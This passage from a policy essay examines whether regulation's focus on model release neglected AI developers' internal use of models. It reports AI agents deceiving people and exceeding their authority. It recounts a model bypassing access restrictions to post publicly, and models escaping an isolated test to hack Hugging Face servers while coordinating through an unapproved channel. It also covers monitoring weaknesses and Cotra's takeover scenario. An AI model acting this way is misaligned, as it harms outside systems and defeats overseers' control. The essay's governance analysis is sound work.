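They expected each of these measures to fail sometimes and wanted companies to use them together, so that one could catch what another missed. They also suggested that governments offer companies energy and better security in return for information. But they left each company to set up its own board, and a board that depends on the company may struggle to stop a profitable project.

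### From theft to risk reports

The same year, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published Acharya and Delaney's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, which focused more on theft. The paper argued that AI companies' security was probably too weak to keep out a determined foreign state. It also raised the same concern as Apollo, that future models might copy themselves without permission or corrupt their successors.

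In August 2025, *The Hidden AI Frontier*, published in AI Frontiers, presented the case to a wider audience. It described unreleased models as America's greatest technological advantage and a serious vulnerability. A thief who waits for a public release gets a model that is already months old, so a country trying to take the lead would want to steal one before its release. The article also cited an accident that July, when a US government employee leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

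Acharya and Delaney did not expect the market to solve this. Protection against the most capable attackers would cost more than a single company could afford, and it would slow research. Some of the work, such as fixing widely used free software, would help competitors just as much. And a company that invested only after a breach might be too late, because good security takes time to build.

They wanted the government to require more information about companies' best in-house systems and to test models earlier in development. Seven months earlier, Trump had revoked the order that imposed the previous reporting duties. They also saw a benefit in the delay before release, since security firms could use a new model to find and fix flaws before criminals had a model as capable. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected cybersecurity partners.

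By then SB 53 was in force, and companies had to send California summaries of their internal risks without much guidance on what to put in them. Delaney and colleagues proposed a format on 27 April 2026. A company would argue that its internal use was acceptably safe by considering three things, for AI systems and for employees alike:

- **Means:** whether the model or employee is capable of causing serious harm without getting caught.
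- **Motive:** whether the model or employee is inclined to do so.
- **Opportunity:** whether access controls and monitoring would leave room for it.

An argument that a model lacks the means will probably fail first, because models keep improving. An argument that it lacks the opportunity holds only while somebody keeps testing the controls. Delaney and colleagues therefore expected motive to matter most in the long run. But motive is hard to measure, because models sometimes fake good behaviour.

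They also proposed that a company that trains an in-house model to carry out much longer tasks should send the regulator a new argument about means within 14 days, because the old one no longer holds. A company that only adds one tool could wait for the next quarterly report, which is meant to catch many small changes that add up. If the 14 days ran from the day staff got access, officials would have heard about Mythos Preview under this rule by 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement.

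Delaney and colleagues ask a company to show that internal use adds little risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public. This standard keeps the report focused on what is different about in-house models, but it is debatable because it gets easier to meet as companies release stronger models, even if the absolute danger is growing.

### What companies might disclose

Charnock and colleagues presented a more detailed list, with four categories, at a workshop in Seoul in 2026. They discuss what a company might lose by answering questions in each category.

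| Category | Example of a disclosure | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The share of in-house computing that goes to internally deployed models | Competitors learn its strategy and may speed up their own research |
| Use | The kinds of task the models do | Competitors learn how it works |
| Safeguards | Scores on tests for misalignment | Attackers, or the models themselves, may learn about weaknesses |
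| Governance | Which uses the company forbids, and roughly how many employees have access | Embarrassment if the rules are poor |

They chose four priorities for companies unwilling to disclose everything. A company would say what worrying behaviour it monitors for and how it would respond, how its in-house models differ in ability from its public ones, what safeguards the in-house models have, and what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details.

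Charnock and colleagues considered putting this information in system cards, which companies already know how to write. They preferred a separate report, updated at least every 90 days, because a system card describes a particular released model. A company that used an in-house model for research unconnected with that release would have no obvious place in the card to mention it.

They accepted that having to publish findings could discourage a company from looking too closely, and that a company could understate its risks without outsiders easily noticing. They thought companies had only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later prove them wrong. That seems optimistic for a model that nobody outside the company may ever examine. They agreed that outside access would help, and METR had by then begun to get some.

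### METR's assessment of four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable in-house models between 16 February and 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies shared the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. They also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how quickly it was improving.

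METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR used the same three headings as Delaney and colleagues, who had taken them from METR's forthcoming work.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were significantly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions. METR based this on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and what the companies said about their own use of agents.

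**Motive.** Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model and found weaknesses in the monitoring. METR thought these would be very hard for current models to exploit, because a model has to do much of its planning in notes that monitors can read.

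METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

The exercise was new in its timing, because METR designed it to run periodically, whether or not a company was releasing a model. METR assessed companies rather than particular models. The exercise's dates happened to include 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview. METR considers periodic assessment of companies much more promising for assessing misalignment than the usual assessment of one model at its release. It tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

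The assessment was still voluntary. The companies could not veto the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn earlier without METR telling anyone. They could also remove or anonymise confidential details, and METR disclosed these changes only where it thought the details mattered a great deal to its conclusions. METR admitted it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stands by its findings, and nothing suggests they are wrong, but an evaluator in this position has a reason to be polite. Chan, interviewed in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), said "you have to stay on their good side" when describing relations with the companies.

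### The "undisclosed-models loophole"

By early July 2026, people with quite different worries had also taken up the subject. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* praised the Trump administration's recent AI measures but warned that the measures missed models known only to a company's staff. It estimated that these models were about two months ahead of the public ones.

One of the measures did affect use inside a company. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department lifted the controls in stages by the end of the month. The controls named only those two models, and the institute pointed out that the same employees could freely have used a hypothetical stronger successor, "Mythos 5.5".

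The June executive order had a similar gap, because its voluntary review covers models that a company plans to give to outsiders. The order also lets officials and developers discuss models still under development, but the institute could not tell whether that included testing them. The institute added that the government had no visibility into Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model.

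The institute proposed three remedies: extending the voluntary review to unreleased models, compelling companies to give agencies access, or having companies report on these models regularly, perhaps every month. The first two would apply once a model matched or beat the company's best other model on the government's classified tests, even if the company had no plans to release it. This trigger would cover only cyber capabilities at first, so a model that was very good at AI research but not at cyber tasks might escape it.

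Apollo had worried about a company growing too powerful for democratic institutions to check, while the institute worried more about foreign spies and about American agencies having weaker tools than an AI company's staff. The two groups could still support many of the same reporting rules.

### OpenAI's long-running model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model it had built to work by itself for very long periods had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. Only some OpenAI staff could use the model. On 20 July, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the model had then behaved in ways the company's tests had not caught.

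In one internal evaluation, the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on the company's Slack. Instead, it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public website, and got around restrictions on outside access to do so. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. Although the result was harmless and apparently useful, a model that no outsider could use had affected people outside the company.

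OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It designed new tests based on the failures, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows an entire session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged the behaviour they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access several weeks before telling the public about any of this.

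By OpenAI's account, this is roughly how internal use should work. Few people had access to the model, someone was monitoring it, and the company stopped using it when things went wrong. But OpenAI alone judged whether the model was safe enough to bring back.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A day later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were behind an intrusion that Hugging Face had reported the previous week. OpenAI had been measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped the isolated test environment, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

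The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had evaluated in June ahead of its release, and what OpenAI first called "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, the company clarified that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says this prototype was the main cause of the incident. The term "pre-release" had suggested that the model would go through the usual tests before reaching customers. Because OpenAI had no plans to release it, a rule triggered by release would never have applied.

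OpenAI had missed several warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting the environments they worked in.

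The safeguards also differed from those on a public product. The company had reduced the models' refusals and switched off other protections so that it could measure their full ability. OpenAI's technical report says its production guardrails would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. Switching off a safeguard that blocks attacks makes sense when testing whether a model can attack. There is much less reason to omit an alarm, which could warn staff without affecting the test.

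Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices studying what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents coordinated the attack over several days through a message board nobody had approved.

The attack may not count as internal use under Kwon and Casper's definition, because OpenAI was still testing these models. A rule that took effect when staff began practical work might therefore have come too late. Even SB 1047 would have allowed evaluation before its main assessment. The Next Web notes that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the prototype either. METR's original warning fits the case better because it covered more than internal use.

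### Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta each said that their own models had hacked real systems during "pre-deployment testing", according to Axios. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anthropic's models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anthropic's case is weaker evidence about unreleased models than the Hugging Face case, since only one of the three was reserved for the company's own use, but it shows that OpenAI was not the only company whose tests had reached outsiders.

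None of these cases closely resembles Apollo's scenarios. OpenAI said its models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark, and there is no sign that they were secretly seeking power for themselves. Their behavior is much closer to METR's finding in May that agents would break rules to finish a hard task. The harm was also far smaller than the catastrophes that SB 53 and most scaling policies address. But after July, people could no longer reasonably call the danger from unreleased models hypothetical.

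### Pauses, pledges and outside checks

OpenAI immediately tightened the controls on its research systems and accepted that this would slow its work. In an August post on pacing development, it acknowledged that, as models improve, "the risks associated with developing and testing them internally also grow". It said it had acted because of both the attack and its early findings about Astra's cyber capabilities.

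OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also stopped other work on its research systems and reviewed individual jobs before letting them resume, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes. A significant number of jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. The company also extended its monitoring beyond the riskiest internal deployments.

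In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to having outside evaluators embedded in his company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and an external auditor. The accord's main limitation is that it is voluntary, as the Associated Press indicated in its headline, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

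The next day METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face attack and on similar problems across the industry. METR's published updates show more checks that autumn:

- On 20 October and 5 November it published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on misalignment and on automated research.
- On 22 October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its in-house agents. They found a number of new weaknesses.

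The test at OpenAI resembles what Altman had promised, but METR had run a very similar test at Anthropic in March, before any of the incidents became known.

| | Before the disclosures of July 2026 | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Government | California and New York adopt duties on internal use; a federal order sets up voluntary review before release | White House accord; METR's testimony to the Senate |
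| Outside checks | METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, tests its monitoring, and assesses four companies | METR and Redwood Research staff investigate the attack and test OpenAI's monitoring; Anthropic and OpenAI promise embedded evaluators |
| Company practice | Anthropic adds a 24-hour review before wide internal use; OpenAI pauses its long-running model | OpenAI pauses training and other research work, widens its monitoring, and describes a safety review before internal deployment |

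The California and New York laws and the first outside assessments came before the incidents, so arguments about what might happen had been enough to prompt them. The main response to the incidents came from companies, which stopped work and promised to give more outsiders access. Congress had its first concrete case to examine, but the new federal accord still depended on the companies' cooperation.

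## Whether the focus on release caused the neglect

By the autumn of 2026, lawmakers, outside evaluators and AI companies were all working on the risks of internal use. The claim that a focus on release had delayed this work has four steps. The first, that policy instruments tied their duties to release, can be checked by reading the instruments.

| Date | Instrument | Main trigger | Treatment of internal use |
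|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 | Publishing each version | None |
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | A major public release | Protects unreleased weights from theft; no rule on use |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Dangerous abilities | Covers staff as well as customers, mostly from level 3 |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Computing power used in training | Reports on unreleased models; no planned questions about use |
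| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Dangerous abilities, with a stricter limit for release than for development | Few limits below the critical rating |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Dangerous abilities | Suggests monitoring but promises little |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Stages of a model's lifecycle | Depends on what "deploying" means |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act | For models, placing on the market | Disputed |
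| August 2024 | California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training, then first use beyond training and testing | Assessment before use; ban on dangerous use |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Release, for public reports | Separate duties to manage risks and send summaries |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Release, for public reports | Nearly the same as California |
| June 2026 | Federal order on advanced models | A planned public release | No requirement |
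| July 2026 | Illinois' SB 315 | Release, for public reports | Similar to California, with annual audits |

Nine of these date from 2019 to 2024, and only three relied mainly on release: the GPT-2 process, the White House commitments and the EU AI Act. That count seems to weaken the first step of the argument, but the other six constrained companies very little at the time. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the Seoul text left much of the timing to the companies. The strictest rules in the companies' scaling policies were written for models more dangerous than any they yet had. The companies' visible actions in these years, such as bringing in outside testers and publishing system cards, mostly happened around a release.

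### Testing before release came before the rules

At the start, testing, reporting and scrutiny tended to come before those duties, although the claim's next step is that they followed. OpenAI had the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test GPT-4 for abilities such as persuasion and long-term planning before releasing it in March 2023, when no government had yet asked for such tests.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about what the companies should do. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023, about two months before the White House commitments. They rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that companies should assess risks before deployment scored 1.9, among the highest ratings, and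 nobody disagreed with it.

Schuett and colleagues had drawn some of their survey statements from what companies already did, such as risk assessment before deployment. They thought that companies experiment with such practices, the best methods spread, standards bodies write them down, and legislators adopt the standards. Nothing shows that the White House worked from this survey. Still, when the government asked for testing before release, companies were already doing it and experts already approved of it, so the early release triggers probably reflected an existing habit more than they created one.

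### Safety writers had described the danger by 2022

The third step is that internal use got less attention than its risk warranted. Whether this is true depends on whose attention one means. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes in detail a hypothetical catastrophe that begins with a company using its own model.

A fictional company, Magma, trains a model called Alex by rewarding it when people approve of its work on many kinds of task. During training, Alex has no direct access to the internet. It learns that it gets the most reward by looking honest and obedient, and by deceiving people when they will not notice. Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on research, including better chips and better AI training software. This research produces more and better copies, and Magma's staff understand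 less and less of what is happening in their datacentre. Eventually the copies can get more reward by taking control than by pleasing people, so they try to take over.

Cotra calls the stage when the copies start this research "deployment". Under OpenAI's policy of the following year, much the same activity would have counted as development. Safety researchers and policy writers were using one word for two events, and someone who read that a model needed checks "before deployment" could have taken it to mean either.

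Cotra's story also describes a problem that earlier testing would not solve. She assumes that Magma does the safety work needed to sell a model, such as training it not to produce prejudiced speech or delete a customer's code. She thinks a model could pass all tests for such behavior and still seize power when it had the chance. If she is right, a company that ran its usual tests before internal use instead of before release would only get the same false reassurance sooner.

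In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) used the same fictional company to ask what a careful developer should do. He called the danger from Magma's own systems "action risk" and thought that free access to the internet might be enough for a misaligned system to escape control. He wanted Magma to keep looking for security holes and for ways an AI system might manipulate its staff. But he also wanted the company to use AI in-house for safety research and to have some AI systems check others. People who shared his worries therefore had reason to want internal use to continue, but carefully.

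In a companion essay, *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, Karnofsky imagined an agency that would track the most powerful AI projects and censure or shut down dangerous ones. It would start work while a company was still building its system rather than wait for a release. The agency could be anything from a private non-profit to a treaty body, and for most of the essay he assumed that its power would come mainly from governments' respect for its advice. A legislator could take the general idea from the essay but would still have to write the law.

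These essays were about AI that did not exist. Cotra thought transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world through an explosion of research, might plausibly arrive in 15 to 30 years. She gave it a more than 5% chance of arriving within ten years, and called her exact scenario very unlikely. An official who read her in 2022 could have agreed with all her arguments and still decided to deal with more immediate problems.

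In the 2023 survey, people closer to policy gave an average score of 1.0, or "somewhat agree", to the statement that companies should treat internal deployments similarly to external ones. The average for all 50 statements was 1.39. Respondents did not explain their ratings, and some may have wanted strict but different rules for internal use. The idea was at least familiar enough to be included in the survey.

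So the neglect was mainly in law and in practical testing. Writers on AI takeover had placed the danger inside the company, and governance specialists knew of the issue but gave it a lower priority. Even the takeover literature overlooked part of the danger, though. Cotra thought a misbehaving model could do only limited damage during training, because it would be confined to Magma's servers and easy to shut down. In July 2026, models attacked Hugging Face from a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

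Whether developers' internal use of models got less attention than its risk warranted also depends on the year. A model like GPT-2 could do almost nothing inside a company, so there was little to neglect. By early 2026, models were writing much of the code at leading developers, while most outside testing still centred on release. The shortfall must have grown in between, but nobody has estimated the risk well enough to say when it became serious.

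### Other explanations and what they predict

The last step of the argument is that internal use would have received more attention under a different framing. The best way to test this is to ask whether something else explains the record as well or better. Five alternative explanations appear, directly or indirectly, in the literature.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Models were too weak for internal use to matter | Attention grows as models do more work, whatever the trigger |
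| Misuse by outsiders was the nearest harm | Rules on customers and on theft, but few on staff use |
| Secrecy hid internal use | Company staff worry before outsiders do; attention jumps after disclosures |
| Developers resisted rules on research | Policies and laws avoid research, or lose such rules before they pass |
| The line between research and use is hard to draw | Vague terms or broad exemptions wherever lawmakers try to draw it |

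**Weak models.** The timing fits fairly well with the explanation that policy overlooked internal use because models were too weak for it to matter much. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, Apollo Research published its report in April, and California adopted SB 53 in September. Expectations may have mattered as much as the models. Apollo's report quoted Dario Amodei's forecast from that March that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The essays of 2022 had contained much of the same argument about AI research, yet no government regulated internal use that year or the next. The argument seems to have persuaded lawmakers only once it plausibly applied to existing models. But some people acted on it earlier, since SB 1047 and Anthropic's first scaling policy both covered internal use before models did much work in-house.

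Fear of misuse by outsiders explains two pieces of evidence better than a focus on release does. The first is the White House commitments, which covered guarding the weights of unreleased models but not how staff used those models. If the drafters had simply thought that an unreleased model was safe, they would have had no reason to make companies guard its weights. If they were mainly worried about outsiders, they would have wanted the weights guarded against thieves and left staff use alone. The second is the 2023 survey, in which protection against espionage scored 1.6, while treating internal deployments similarly to external ones scored only 1.0.

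Secrecy appears to explain only part of the neglect. Outsiders knew little about internal use, but employees knew a good deal, so if ignorance was the main problem, employees should have been keener on controls. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, 25 of the 51 respondents worked at AI companies, and the researchers found no significant difference between sectors on any single statement. They could easily have missed one, though, because only 13 respondents were academics and 13 came from civil society. Secrecy helps explain why companies and Congress reacted so quickly to the disclosures of July 2026, but not why the Bureau of Industry and Security, which could compel companies to answer, planned no questions specifically about use.

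Kwon and Casper explain why a company might resist rules on internal use. Isolating development computers from the internet, vetting suppliers and watching for insider threats all cost money and slow research, while the first company to automate its research gains an advantage that keeps growing. Their argument is based on incentives, and they cite no record of lobbying.

The survey is only weak evidence for this explanation. On average, company employees agreed with the 50 statements more than academics did, the opposite of what general resistance would produce. They were less supportive of pausing development when a model showed dangerous abilities (1.4, against 1.9 among everyone else) and of notifying a government before deployment, but neither difference was statistically significant. The veto of SB 1047 and the softening of New York's bill also fit this explanation, but both could equally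 have happened because the governors found the bills too broad.

It is hard to define which internal uses of a model count as research. Kwon and Casper point out that a narrow exemption for research would burden harmless experiments, while a broad one would let companies call almost anything research. California and New York left "extensively" undefined, and the limits of the EU's research exclusion remain unsettled. Cotra had expected this difficulty. She thought that in reality, unlike in her simplified story, there would be "no real line between 'deploying today's model' and 'training tomorrow's model.'"

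Chemical regulators have drawn such lines, however. Under the American rules, as Stix and colleagues describe them, a company researching a new substance must assess the health risks and warn everyone who may be exposed, including its own employees. This lighter treatment applies only while the company makes small quantities solely for research. To try the substance with a few customers, it must state the maximum quantity and the maximum number of people exposed, and persuade the Environmental Protection Agency that the trial poses no unreasonable risk. A new pesticide needs a permit before this kind of testing can begin.

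An AI law could similarly cap how many employees may use a model, or ban using its output outside the experiment, until the company has assessed the model. The difficulty of drawing the line therefore explains vague rules better than it explains having no rules. These examples also complicate Kwon and Casper's view that AI law inherited its blind spots from product regulation. Product regulation includes rules for use before sale, but AI lawmakers mostly borrowed its other rules.

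### The case for putting release first

The priority may also have been right. METR criticised the focus on release but accepted that it would make sense if most of the danger came from malicious users or very wide use. Those dangers depend heavily on how many people use a model.

Suppose that one person in 100,000 would try to use a model for serious harm. A product with 100 million users would then have about 1,000 such users, while a company with 5,000 employees would most likely have no such employees. Evaluators with time for only one thorough test should therefore test whether the public version would help those 1,000 people. This was a good argument for the models of 2019 to 2023, which did little without a person directing them, and much of the attention to release was probably justified.

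The argument depends on the user being the source of the harm. A stolen model is dangerous even if it never had a customer. The risk from an AI agent that exceeds its instructions depends on how many actions it takes and what it has permission to do. Having many customers can even be a reason to worry about internal use, because if an in-house model puts a flaw into the training code for its successor, everyone who uses the successor may be affected.

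A good reason to put release first does not justify leaving out internal use. The Bureau of Industry and Security could have asked what developers' staff used the models for by adding a few lines to its planned questions, without taking evaluators away from other work.

If officials had deliberately put release first, some would probably have compared its risks with those of developers' own use and explained the choice. Google did something like this in its later policies, when it said that background checks and access restrictions already dealt with misuse by employees. The White House commitments contain no such comparison, which makes it more likely that their drafters reached a defensible priority without weighing the alternative, though they may have discussed it in private.

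### What "deploy" could have covered

Stix and colleagues found that "deploy" could cover more than release in most of the legal texts they reviewed. Colorado's AI Act defines it as to "use" a high-risk AI system. Three bills in Congress and one in Vermont go further and count an organisation as a deployer if it operates a system for its own purposes. This breadth seems at first to be strong evidence that officials and companies overlooked internal use because they were used to thinking of deployment as release.

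But many of these texts are state bills about a different problem, the use of AI in decisions such as hiring, and a typical deployer is a business that bought its system from someone else. Such a law has to cover internal use, because an employer that screens job applicants with an AI tool may never offer the tool to anyone else. The drafters chose a broad word for that reason, and it would cover an AI developer's research mostly by accident.

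One example from Stix and colleagues shows how little this might achieve. A Washington State bill would have prohibited deployers from using automated tools that contribute to discrimination in important decisions. It might have covered an AI company that used its own system to assign tasks to its research engineers. The company would have had to make sure the system did not discriminate among the engineers, but the ban on discrimination would not have required it to check whether the system was sabotaging their code.

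Many of the texts were also only proposals, including one that Virginia's governor vetoed in March 2025, so nobody had occasion to apply those bills, broadly or narrowly. Stix and colleagues said that they were testing how the language could be read and did not recommend stretching it.

Later laws on the most advanced models, in California, New York and Illinois, use "deploy" only for giving third parties access. The word therefore had a broader meaning in bills about ordinary business software than in laws about the models most likely to be dangerous when used in-house. The three states made up for this by writing separate duties for internal use, so habit can hardly have made them forget about such use.

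The evidence for habit is stronger where a document left the word's meaning open and people then read it narrowly, as the White House did in its 2023 fact sheet on the executive order. The review shows that lawmakers could have used broader language, but not that habit, rather than wording, kept internal use out of the rules.

### Sole cause, contributing cause or symptom

The focus on release was not the only cause of the neglect. If it had been, rules with a different trigger should have covered internal use. Some did, such as SB 1047 and Anthropic's first policy, but Biden's executive order and the EU's notice about computing power did not, despite their early triggers. SB 53 ties public reports to release, yet it has separate duties for internal use. An early trigger was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a rule to cover internal use. Only 13 instruments can be compared, and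 several were copied from one another, but the executive order alone is enough to rule out a single cause.

The best evidence that the focus on release contributed to the neglect comes from comparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's first scaling policies, published three months apart in late 2023. Both companies were selling language models to the public and competing to build stronger ones. The other possible causes, which were weak models, secrecy and the difficulty of drawing lines, affected both in much the same way. Yet Anthropic's deployment safeguards covered use by its own staff, while OpenAI's narrower definition of deployment excluded use by its staff.

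Two companies are a small sample. Anthropic's leaders may also have written a broader definition because they were more worried about employees or misbehaving AI. In that case, their concern would be the underlying cause, and the framing would only be an intermediate step.

The EU's code of practice is a clearer case of harm caused by a trigger. Its drafters paid attention to internal use and asked how developers used their own models, but because of the trigger in the Act, officials may get the answers only shortly before release. A different trigger would have given them the same information sooner.

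There is also a good case that the focus on release was at first an effect of circumstances rather than a cause of the neglect. OpenAI concentrated on publication in 2019 because it feared misuse by outsiders and its model was nearly harmless in-house. Pre-release testing then spread among companies before governments adopted it. A different focus would probably have changed little in those years, since it would have directed attention to a risk that barely existed.

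If the focus on release was only a symptom, it should have faded once its cause was gone. It partly did, as states set duties for internal use and both Google and OpenAI added reviews before some or all internal use. But in June 2026 the new federal order again centered its review on models that developers planned to release. This may have been out of habit, or because the Trump administration wanted to interfere with AI companies as little as possible. A voluntary review shortly before release places very little burden on them.
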